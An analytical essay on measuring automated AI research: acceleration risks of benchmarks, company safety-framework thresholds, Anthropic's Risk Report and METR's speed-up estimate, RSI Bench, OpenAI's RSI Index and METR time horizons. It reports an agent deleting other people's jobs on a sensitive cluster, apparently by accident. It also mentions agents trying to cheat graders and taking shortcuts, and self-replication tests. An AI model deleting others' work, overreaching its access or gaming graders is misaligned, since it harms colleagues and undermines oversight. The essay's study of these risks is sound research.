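In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, of the funder Open Philanthropy, was preparing to fund better measurements of language models. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, she expected the work to make powerful AI arrive sooner, partly because it might demonstrate commercial uses and prompt more investment. A LessWrong commenter later made a similar point about tests meant to persuade people who think AI is a fad. Evaluators want those people to take the risks seriously. AI companies also want to persuade them, because a doubter who changes their mind may become an investor, and evaluators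 can't control which of the two happens.

Neither Cotra nor the commenter cites an investment that followed from a test score, and it would be difficult to identify one. Investors can also look at a company's revenue, try its products, and read the many good results it publishes. A test of AI research might have more influence than most tests, since few outsiders can judge from an ordinary product how well it would do research. But rivals hardly need a test to learn that the leading companies are trying to automate AI research. Lermen notes in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that OpenAI has set a public goal of full AI researchers by 2028. A high score could still persuade rivals that the goal was closer than they had thought.

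### Published detail helps competitors

An account of how testers obtained a score can reveal much more about how to build AI systems than the score itself, because testers often have to write tools and instructions that bring out what a model can do. *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023) describes such work at ARC Evals, which became METR. The testers wrote a small program that let a language model run code and hand parts of a task to new copies of itself. They checked whether the model could perform steps towards copying itself onto other computers. Barnes worried that such work could leak techniques, or alert people to abilities that they would then try to build into products.

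One suggestive case is AutoGPT, an early program that let a model pursue a goal over many steps. A LessWrong commenter thought that ARC Evals may have inspired AutoGPT's creators, because they had read about the tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The commenter guessed that this made at most a few weeks' difference, since many people were already building similar programs.

Prices are better evidence that companies value secrecy. Two founders of environment start-ups independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so most of the price of an exclusive deal is for keeping the tasks from competitors. Anthropic's decision to have METR withhold evidence from its public report is consistent with this, though a company may also have self-interested reasons for secrecy.

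Barnes replied that the risk is acceptable as long as evaluators do only a small part of all the work on getting more capability out of models, and that they should keep new techniques to themselves by default. This is a good answer for testers who work with public models, since companies and hobbyists are trying the same things with far more people. It is less reassuring for investigators inside a company. Suppose they publish that their company now uses AI to screen research ideas, and that this has halved the computing power it uses on failed experiments. Every competitor then knows that the approach works, and finding that out may take more resources than any other step.

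The risk that developers will use a measurement for tuning, training or automated search applies mainly to benchmarks, since nobody can train a model on a staff survey or an account of where computing power went. Company records and investigations are more likely to speed up research by revealing a method that works.

### Why AI research is harder than bioweapons

Evaluators also test whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. A company has little to gain and a lot to lose from a model that is good at this, so if the company optimises against the test at all, it will probably try to lower the score.

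On LessWrong, someone who had worked on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons of mass destruction, was uneasy that somebody might use it to make a model more dangerous. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner replied that this was less of a worry, because companies' profit motive here matches the common interest and much of the benefit comes when they use the test to improve their products. Steiner had more doubts about benchmarks of machine learning, software engineering and research. In the discussion of Humanity's Last Exam, a defender of measurement made almost the same distinction. The commenter did not expect AI researchers to optimize models for tests of bioterrorism or cybercrime, but called automated research "much dicier".

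The distinction between commercial and other capabilities isn't perfectly clear. Another commenter expected that companies would optimise for biology and chemistry tasks with legitimate uses, and that dishonest companies might also target tests of harmful behaviour. But AI research is clearly a commercial capability. Anthropic already relies on AI to speed up its research, so it wants to fix the weaknesses that a test of this ability would reveal.

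A company that considers skill at AI research dangerous still has a reason to keep it for itself. In June 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's report on its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which described new measures to limit Claude's help with requests aimed at frontier AI development, citing recent models' ability to accelerate their own development. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should make sure its own staff can't use it for this either. Doing so would mean giving up a large part of the company's advantage, whereas it could withhold help with bioweapons from everyone and lose almost nothing.

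### Steiner's argument and the replies

The exchange with the WMDP researcher was part of a longer one. By March 2025 Steiner had asked LessWrong's readers to explain why anyone considers capability benchmarks to be safety work. The argument behind the question has three premises, the last of which Steiner left unstated:

- Knowing how good models are at machine learning does little for most safety research, and it is unclear how legislators or enforcers would use the knowledge.
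- Someone building an AI to do machine learning research would benefit from a benchmark that shows where it needs to improve.
- Without the benchmark, that person would not get equally good help as soon.

If all three premises hold, building the benchmark probably does more for capabilities than for safety. Commenters disputed the premise that the knowledge has little use, replying that rules need measurable thresholds and that results may change the minds of policymakers who doubt AI's importance. The replies about acceleration are mostly about what developers would have had without the benchmark.

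One commenter suggested that AI companies already have "all kinds of internal benchmarks", so a public one would inform everyone else without helping the companies much. But Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said in July 2024 that there was not much evidence of really good benchmarks hidden inside the companies (Filan 2024, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*). This may be partly because the work is tedious. Someone has to organise a lot of people and check the data, which is broken by default. The companies have more reason to do that work now that they are buying environments and building their own. Even if they have excellent tests, smaller developers may not, and a public benchmark would help those developers more.

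A user posting as throwaway 2025 argued that progress isn't limited by a lack of benchmarks showing developers where to improve, and that adding more is extremely unlikely to make a significant difference. This is plausible for benchmarks used to find weaknesses, because a company whose models write most of its code sees their failures every day. It is much less convincing for benchmarks used as training material. Barber and Denain call the creation of environments and tasks "a key bottleneck" for scaling capabilities, and most of the evidence about the market for them is newer than the exchange. A benchmark that comes with hundreds of reusable tasks and reliable graders supplies something companies are short of, while one that shows only where models are weak probably doesn't.

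Another reply was that a benchmark can be good for evaluating a skill but poor for training it, because its tasks cover only a small part of the field. Work by Cai and colleagues supports this for training on the tasks themselves. Narrow coverage gives much less protection against hill-climbing and automated search, which require only a score that rises when the system gets better. The autoresearch loop optimized a single number, and its changes still carried over to a larger model.

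Steiner's premise that developers would benefit therefore seems right. Whether they would otherwise wait, as the argument also assumes, depends heavily on what the evaluator releases. The argument applies well to a large public set of automatically graded research tasks, but poorly to a handful of tasks that people grade by hand.

Before launching the grants in 2023, Cotra asked 47 relatively senior people who worked on catastrophic risks from AI whether funding better measurements would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. She asked about the real-world abilities of language models in general, so the result can't settle whether measuring AI research in particular would do more good than harm. Two of the written answers suggest why it might be worse. Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests of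 dangerous capabilities, partly because they are less directly aligned with advancing capabilities overall. That reason hardly applies to tests of AI research. Oliver Habryka's answer depended on how much research on frontier agents the grants would encourage. A $5 million training run seemed bad to him, but smaller runs at under $1 million were probably fine.

Survey respondents also had to ignore what else the money and effort could do. Daniel Kokotajlo was as confident in a positive answer as he was on any question of AI strategy, but he still put the chance that Cotra had something better to do at about 50%. throwaway 2025 took a similar view, that more benchmarks would barely speed up AI but building them was probably not the most effective way to make it safer.

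## What better knowledge would change

The value of a measurement depends on who gets the result and what they could do with it. If nobody will act on the result, even a little harm from acceleration is too much to accept.

Suppose a company could use a new model across its research today, or first spend three months improving security, which would cost $1 billion. If the model speeds up research dramatically, going ahead today would cause $5 billion of harm on average, and the delay would prevent all of it. Otherwise, going ahead is harmless. The company thinks there is a 10% chance of a dramatic speed-up, so the expected harm of going ahead today is $500 million. That is less than the cost of the delay, so the company goes ahead.

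With a perfect test, the company would wait one time in ten, at an average cost of $100 million. The test is therefore worth $400 million, before subtracting its price and any acceleration harm. A realistic test is worth less. If it flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, the company waits 17% of the time, which costs $170 million on average. The dangerous models it misses cost another $100 million on average, so the total is $230 million less than with no test.

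Neither test is useful if the company would go ahead whatever the result, perhaps because a rival is close behind. The realistic test can also be useless to leaders who would follow the evidence. If they start out 90% sure that the model is dangerous, they plan to wait. If the test then raises no alarm, their estimate of the chance of danger falls only to two in three, and waiting is still much the better choice.

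The company may also bear only part of the harm. If nine-tenths of the $5 billion falls on other people, the company loses at most $500 million by going ahead, so it has no reason to pay $1 billion for the delay, whatever the test shows. A perfect test would then be worth nothing to the company, but it would still be worth $400 million to society if a government could see the result and order the company to wait.

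### What the companies have promised

A company can commit to acting on a result before it knows what the result will be. Leading AI companies do this, to varying degrees, in published safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and the matching precautions. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose frameworks cover AI that improves AI.

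The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's threshold for AI research as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Because the threshold concerns overall speed-up, scores on a set of research tasks cannot establish whether Anthropic has reached it. Anthropic could also reach the threshold based on a forecast, since expected improvement counts.

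Anthropic treats a doubling as a possible early warning. The danger it has in mind is much larger: feedback that multiplies the effective scale of AI development by somewhere between a thousand and ten billion within a year. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists four pieces of work that the company plans to finish by the time it reaches the threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
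- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for signs of trouble
- systematic assessments of how its models tend to behave, including work on their internal mechanisms
- in-house attempts to break its safeguards that outdo everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws

None of the four is a pause, although Anthropic's original policy included one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive reasoned that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

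OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. AI reaches the "High" level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security. AI reaches the "Critical" level when it can do AI research by itself. The evidence could be an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

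Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. The company reaches the acceleration level when the use of AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the automation level when AI could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Both levels call for tighter security around the models, especially the automation level. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force. Anthropic (2026) issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

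The frameworks need different measurements. OpenAI's "High" level is roughly about labour speed-up, Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's acceleration level are about overall speed-up, and the full-automation levels are about what AI can do without people. One good number will probably help measure only one of these three things.

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had proposed a stricter plan. He considers AI very dangerous once it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. Software progress means gains from better algorithms, data and tools rather than more chips. At that speed, a company that used to halve the computing power needed for a given capability every 12 months would do so every four. Davidson wants a company to pause well before this, at a twofold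 speed-up, unless it already has strong protections, including an outside organisation that signs off on high-stakes decisions and security that can keep out a hostile state. To avoid pausing because of a lucky streak, the company would look for three years' worth of progress within 18 months.

Cotra's arithmetic suggests that Anthropic's early warning comes later than Davidson wanted. Overall progress depends on both algorithms and the computing power used for training, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they used to before the pace of overall progress doubles. By the time Anthropic reaches its warning, its software progress could therefore be close to the pace that Davidson considers dangerous. The comparison is rough because the two thresholds use different baselines.

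Davidson also worried that the speed-up could jump from below twofold to above threefold before a company had 18 months of data. For that case he suggests a test of perhaps ten research tasks, easy enough that any AI capable of tripling the pace would pass. The test doesn't have to measure the speed-up accurately. Such benchmarks can usefully rule out danger, but only until models start to pass.

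### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic publishes periodic assessments of how dangerous its own models are. Its *Risk Report* (2026) of August, which covers the models it had on 15 July, again rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) connects the drop in confidence to the saturation of Anthropic's best task tests, on which models now scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

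Anthropic had a harder test, CoBench, built from problems that its staff had run into and solved. It leaves out problems that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reliably diagnose. A model's score is the share of the remaining problems whose root cause it can find. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the newer Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%.

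These scores fit Anthropic's conclusion that its models could not replace its researchers, but they are hard to convert into a speed. Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points on CoBench, but by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz takes the 1.5 points to be about a month of progress, though he suspects this understates the model. The 85% is also a guess, since no model has yet replaced the staff.

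*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, which differed on the pace of research. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

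METR was right about this, because a central estimate just below two, with wide uncertainty, leaves a large chance that the true figure was above two, even if Anthropic considered that less likely. A reader of the public version could easily have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, METR objected that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

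The August review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the Risk Report covers. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in thirty-two weeks. By then, a finding that the July models posed little risk was of limited use to anyone deciding what to do about the November models.

### Four criteria for a useful evaluation

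Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, judges proposals for safety evaluations by four criteria: whether people can measure the capability rigorously, whether the result is informative over a wide range and not only near a single threshold, whether the capability is clearly worrying, and whether the evaluation would motivate a useful response. He often sees proposals that fail all four.

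Anthropic's threshold does poorly on rigour. Ngo wants evaluations to be simple, because every arbitrary choice gives the evaluator another chance to get a preferred answer. To decide whether progress has doubled, someone has to choose a measure of capability, a baseline period and a way of separating AI's contribution from everything else. METR's estimate for October was about twofold, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, so the threshold lies well inside that range.

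The pace of progress is informative over a wide range, since a reader would draw different conclusions from 1.3, 2 and 5. Reducing it to a yes-or-no question, such as whether it has passed 2, loses most of this information. The danger is the same at 1.97 and 2.03, although a company's obligations might differ.

Ngo singles out automated AI research as a capability that worries only people who already believe AI could cause a catastrophe. One reply was that many people dismiss such a catastrophe because it sounds like science fiction, and that it will seem less far-fetched once AI is visibly automating research. AP (2026) reported METR's finding to a general audience the same day and linked it to calls for a slowdown, but it is unknown whether this alarmed readers who weren't already worried.

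### What companies and governments did

In the first week of November, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and the next day Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told shareholders that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the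 company's research.

By then Anthropic had finished some of the work it had tied to the threshold. It had launched its ambitious security projects by April (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company's in-house search for ways around its safeguards met its goal on 6 October, three months early, although that goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons.

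The logs were further behind. The August Risk Report describes an employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. The company acknowledged that its monitoring still did not cover all employees.

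On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive announced two short delays that went beyond what the policy required (Amodei, 2026). The company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait directly addresses the feedback loop by lengthening the time between building a better model and using it to build the next one.

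It is unclear how much of this the measurements caused. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and in September, before METR finished its work, he had already called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic also has commercial reasons not to slow down. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as closing the loop of AI improving AI, because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise, and says it will not slow the frontier alone.

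Government decisions that followed from these results are harder to find. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) records that in July, before the August report, 1,134 staff at the leading companies signed an open letter asking the United States for a way to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and that the number of signatories later passed 1,300.

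Any arrangement to pace AI development needs a way to tell how fast companies are moving. Brad Carson, a former US congressman, takes pacing to mean that companies need permission before training runs above a certain amount of computing power. A regulator could enforce that without measuring AI research. But Davidson points out that rapid software progress would undermine this kind of check. Rivals can roughly observe how many chips a company has, but this lets them rule out very fast progress only while progress depends on chips. If AI starts finding better algorithms quickly, a company could speed up a lot without exceeding any limit on computing power. Governments would then need information about the research itself, which is the strongest reason for them to pay for collecting it.

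### How far evidence moves opinion

METR's report changed opinions more than it changed policy. According to Mowshowitz, it led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. That is much sooner than most outside researchers had projected, including the *AI 2027* scenario team.

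Ryan Greenblatt had more to revise than Mowshowitz, because he had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz had already expected something like METR's result and made only minor changes to his forecast. This difference fits the arithmetic of the value of information, in which a result is worth much more to someone who was undecided or wrong than to someone who was already confident of it.

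Cotra had taken the risk of faster AI progress seriously for years, so her reaction doesn't show that data can settle the larger dispute. The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gave reasons to doubt that it can. Participants fell into two groups. One expected fast progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. Each group had assumptions that could explain away contrary evidence.

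For example, the models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software around the model and predict that better tools would soon fix it. Success can also be read both ways. As AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, one side expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The other replies that the tasks AI has taken over are unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

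METR reported that it had seen no strong bottlenecks. But Toner and colleagues observe that when no major bottleneck has appeared, it is difficult to know whether none exists or whether one exists but has not started to matter yet. A sceptic can therefore accept everything METR found and still expect progress to plateau next year.

Despite this dispute, the workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and calls for preparation now. They also agreed that better data would be highly valuable, even if hard to interpret. Some of that data would help a government whichever side is right. If AI that can automate AI research needs a lot of new data and trial and error to be useful in other fields, there will be a delay between automation inside the companies and large effects outside them, and policymakers could use that time. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring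 whether models need less data to learn a new task as automation advances, which would help show how long the delay might be.

### Knowledge without a plan

Ngo's last criterion implies an objection to much of this work. If evaluators don't know what action their results should lead to, he thinks working that out first is often more valuable, partly because nobody else will do it. He also expects model releases, demonstrations and early accidents to drive more action than evaluations do.

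Anthropic's record gives the objection some support. The company measured its pace, let outsiders check it and concluded that it had reached its threshold, but nine months earlier it had removed its promise to pause after such a result. Mowshowitz complains that these policies were originally meant to commit a company in advance to a particular response if a particular thing happened. He now expects that if a leading company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way around it. He also doubts that the four pieces of work match the danger. Better security makes it harder to steal a model, but does nothing about progress too fast for society to handle, or about power concentrating in whoever owns the result.

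Still, waiting for a plan before measuring would be a mistake. Davidson's pause depends on 18 months of data, so he wants companies to measure software progress every two months, starting before they see any sign of danger. A company that started measuring only after agreeing on a response would have no reliable baseline for judging whether its pace had doubled. A plan can also depend on earlier measurements. Regulators can't set a sensible limit on the pace of AI research if nobody knows what that pace is or whether independent investigators could verify a company's figure.

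The objection is much stronger against some measurements than others. Anthropic would learn little from another public benchmark showing that models are good at research tasks, and no framework requires action at a particular public score. An estimate of overall speed-up bears directly on Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds, and a government that wanted to pace development would also need one. Before paying for either, a funder could ask the intended users to write down what they would do for different results, such as a speed-up of 1.3, 2 or 3 times. If they would do the same thing in every case, the money would be better spent on helping them develop a plan.

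## Benchmarks built from AI research tasks

Research-task benchmarks measure only task success, so they can't show whether AI research has sped up by 1.3, 2 or 3 times. They can still show which parts of AI research AI systems handle well and how quickly that is changing. Several new benchmarks appeared in the second half of 2026.

### How RSI Bench works

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, released RSI Bench on 2 December 2026. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers. The tasks cover ten areas, including choosing training data, designing model architectures and making finished models run more efficiently.

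For each task, an AI agent gets instructions, code, data, a working solution and a script for checking its progress. It can use up to 12 H100-hours of computing, which is 12 hours on one H100 (a common Nvidia data-centre chip) or three hours on four. Within that budget, it can edit the code, train models and run the checking script as often as it likes. When it stops or runs out of time, Scale copies the submission to a clean machine and scores it on a held-out test, where work fitted only to the checking script will do badly.

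The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves:

score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

In one task, the supplied solution solves 11% of the problems and the best possible result is 100%. An agent that reaches 74% gains 63 of the possible 89 points, so it closes 71% of the gap. An agent that makes the solution worse gets a negative score, as low as −100, and an invalid submission gets 0.

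Each model tries every task three times, and Scale averages all the attempts. Two attempts that score 45 and one that scores −90 therefore average zero. A research team would keep one of the good attempts, so the average understates how useful an agent is when people can easily check its work.

Scale received hundreds of task proposals, and 45 have so far passed all eight of its checks. Reviewers first confirm that a proposal leaves room for improvement and has a realistic budget. Automated tests then check the format of the files, and a model reviews the whole package against 43 criteria. A submission that changes nothing must be graded as invalid. Scale reruns the baseline to measure how much its score varies by chance. Agents then try to cheat the grader, and Scale treats any trick that works as a defect to fix. Four leading agents attempt the task three times each, and a model checks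 the record of every attempt for rule-breaking. Finally, two Scale researchers check that the task is clear, that it is still hard for leading models, and that it separates weaker models from stronger ones.

### What the scores show

Scale tested 13 leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra closed the most of the gap, 29.7% on average, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. The next three models closed about 25% each. The agents made real progress on infrastructure and on post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. They did much worse on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. No model closed more than 6.2% of the gap there on average. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

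These figures don't mean that AI can do 30% of AI research, or 6% of pre-training research. Scale's last check removes tasks that leading models already find easy, so the average is low partly by design. The top of the scale may also be out of reach. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as an example of a best possible score. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data, and no model can predict text perfectly. If a pre-training task used that scale, an agent that cut the loss from 3.0 to 2.8 would score only 6.7, however valuable the improvement was.

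Progress at the leading companies can look tiny on such a scale too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out data from its codebase. Log-perplexity, a standard form of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. The total fall was less than 0.1, over a period that began with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

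OpenAI's pre-training therefore sped up sharply in the same year that agents barely improved Scale's pre-training tasks. People's ideas, larger training runs or stronger internal models could each explain the difference. The tasks may also be too small to show what AI contributes, since an agent can't do much pre-training in 12 H100-hours.

Anthropic is an even clearer case of fast progress alongside low scores. In October, METR found that the pace of progress there had doubled, and according to Mowshowitz, it concluded that AI probably accounts for most of that increase. Yet Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released the following month, closes little more than a quarter of the gap on RSI Bench. Anthropic may have stronger models that it hasn't released, but a simpler explanation is that its researchers choose the problems and catch the mistakes, so an agent can be very useful to them without being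 able to do a whole task well.

Yi and Gosai conclude that RSI "isn't here yet". Their results support this if RSI means AI developing its successors without people. They suggest that an AI system would at least have to be proficient at these tasks to do that, and none is. But the results don't show how strong the feedback from AI already is.

Changes in the score may be more informative than its level. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9, and its successor gained 4.8 points in what Yi and Gosai describe as about a month. That average gain across 45 tasks could come from modest gains on most of them, or from gains of 72 points on three and none on the rest. These would have very different implications for AI research, so anyone using the benchmark to follow progress should look at the ten areas separately.

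### OpenAI's RSI Index

OpenAI has its own measure, called the RSI Index, which it reported for its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes an internal set of tests based on real AI research. The work includes debugging research systems, running experiments, improving another model, and optimising training recipes and kernels (the small programs that do the heavy calculations on a chip). GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI lists the index alongside results on four tests:

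| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| KernelGen | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT | 9.7% | 14.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| **RSI Index** | **57.9%** | **56.3%** | **41.9%** | **41.7%** |

The index isn't a simple average of the four tests, which would give Sol 47.3%, and no other weighting fits all four models. Luna does worse than GPT-5.5 on three tests and only 0.8 points better on debugging, yet its index is slightly higher. A weighted average could match both models' index scores only if debugging had about 80% of the weight. That weighting would put Terra above 58%, but OpenAI reports 56.3%. So either the index includes tests that OpenAI hasn't listed, or OpenAI combines the scores in some other way.

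Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an explainer on a Chinese technology site, rightly concludes from the missing tasks, weights and formula that the 57.9% is neither the share of tasks that Sol passed nor a measure of how close OpenAI is to RSI. Outsiders also can't judge how well the tasks represent OpenAI's research or what one of its researchers would score.

The individual results are more useful than the index. Sol scored 32 points higher than GPT-5.5 on kernels but only 7 points higher on NanoGPT, where it also scored below the cheaper Terra. If the NanoGPT test resembles the public training speedrun of that name, OpenAI's models were much better at fixing and speeding up existing systems than at finding better ways to train. RSI Bench shows a similar pattern.

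On the same day, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three models reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. A model can therefore score 57.9% without reaching the threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the threshold corresponds to 60% or 95%. The index could be useful inside OpenAI, where staff know what is in it and can run the same tests on each new model. OpenAI could publish the index's weights without revealing the tasks, which it has reason to keep secret.

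Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, updated in October 2026, is a separate benchmark with almost the same name. Vals AI compares models against published results, people and other leading models. Its scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

### RE-Bench and the comparison with people

Scale scores agents against a starting solution and a theoretical best, so a reader can't tell whether a good researcher would get 15 or 60 on the same task. Two years earlier, METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had addressed this problem by testing human experts as well as AI agents. In it, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven research engineering problems, such as making a kernel run faster, and agents worked on the same problems under the same conditions. The experts made some progress in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%, so the problems were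 hard but possible.

Which group scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents tried solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of these solutions achieved nearly nothing, but a few were excellent, and two models each wrote a faster kernel than any of the nine experts who tried that problem. The researchers counted only the best of several attempts, which favors occasional excellent solutions much more than Scale's average does.

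In 2024, a two-hour test alone would have suggested that AI had already overtaken expert engineers. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* describes a related effect among newer models, in which different models do better over different lengths of time. The ranking on RSI Bench might therefore change if agents had 100 H100-hours instead of 12.

METR has since added RE-Bench's seven tasks to the larger set it uses to estimate time horizons. Later models' results on them count toward that estimate, and the direct comparison with the 61 experts is no longer prominent. Leading models' time horizons now exceed the eight hours the experts had, so the seven tasks alone probably no longer distinguish the strongest models very well.

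### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

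chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

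A four-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The professionals who set the times were new to each task, so an engineer who already knew the codebase might finish a "four-hour" task much sooner. A model's chance of success also varies across tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks close to that length, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

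In November 2026 METR published a major update to its time horizon plot in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that are more open-ended and others that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

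The trend is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

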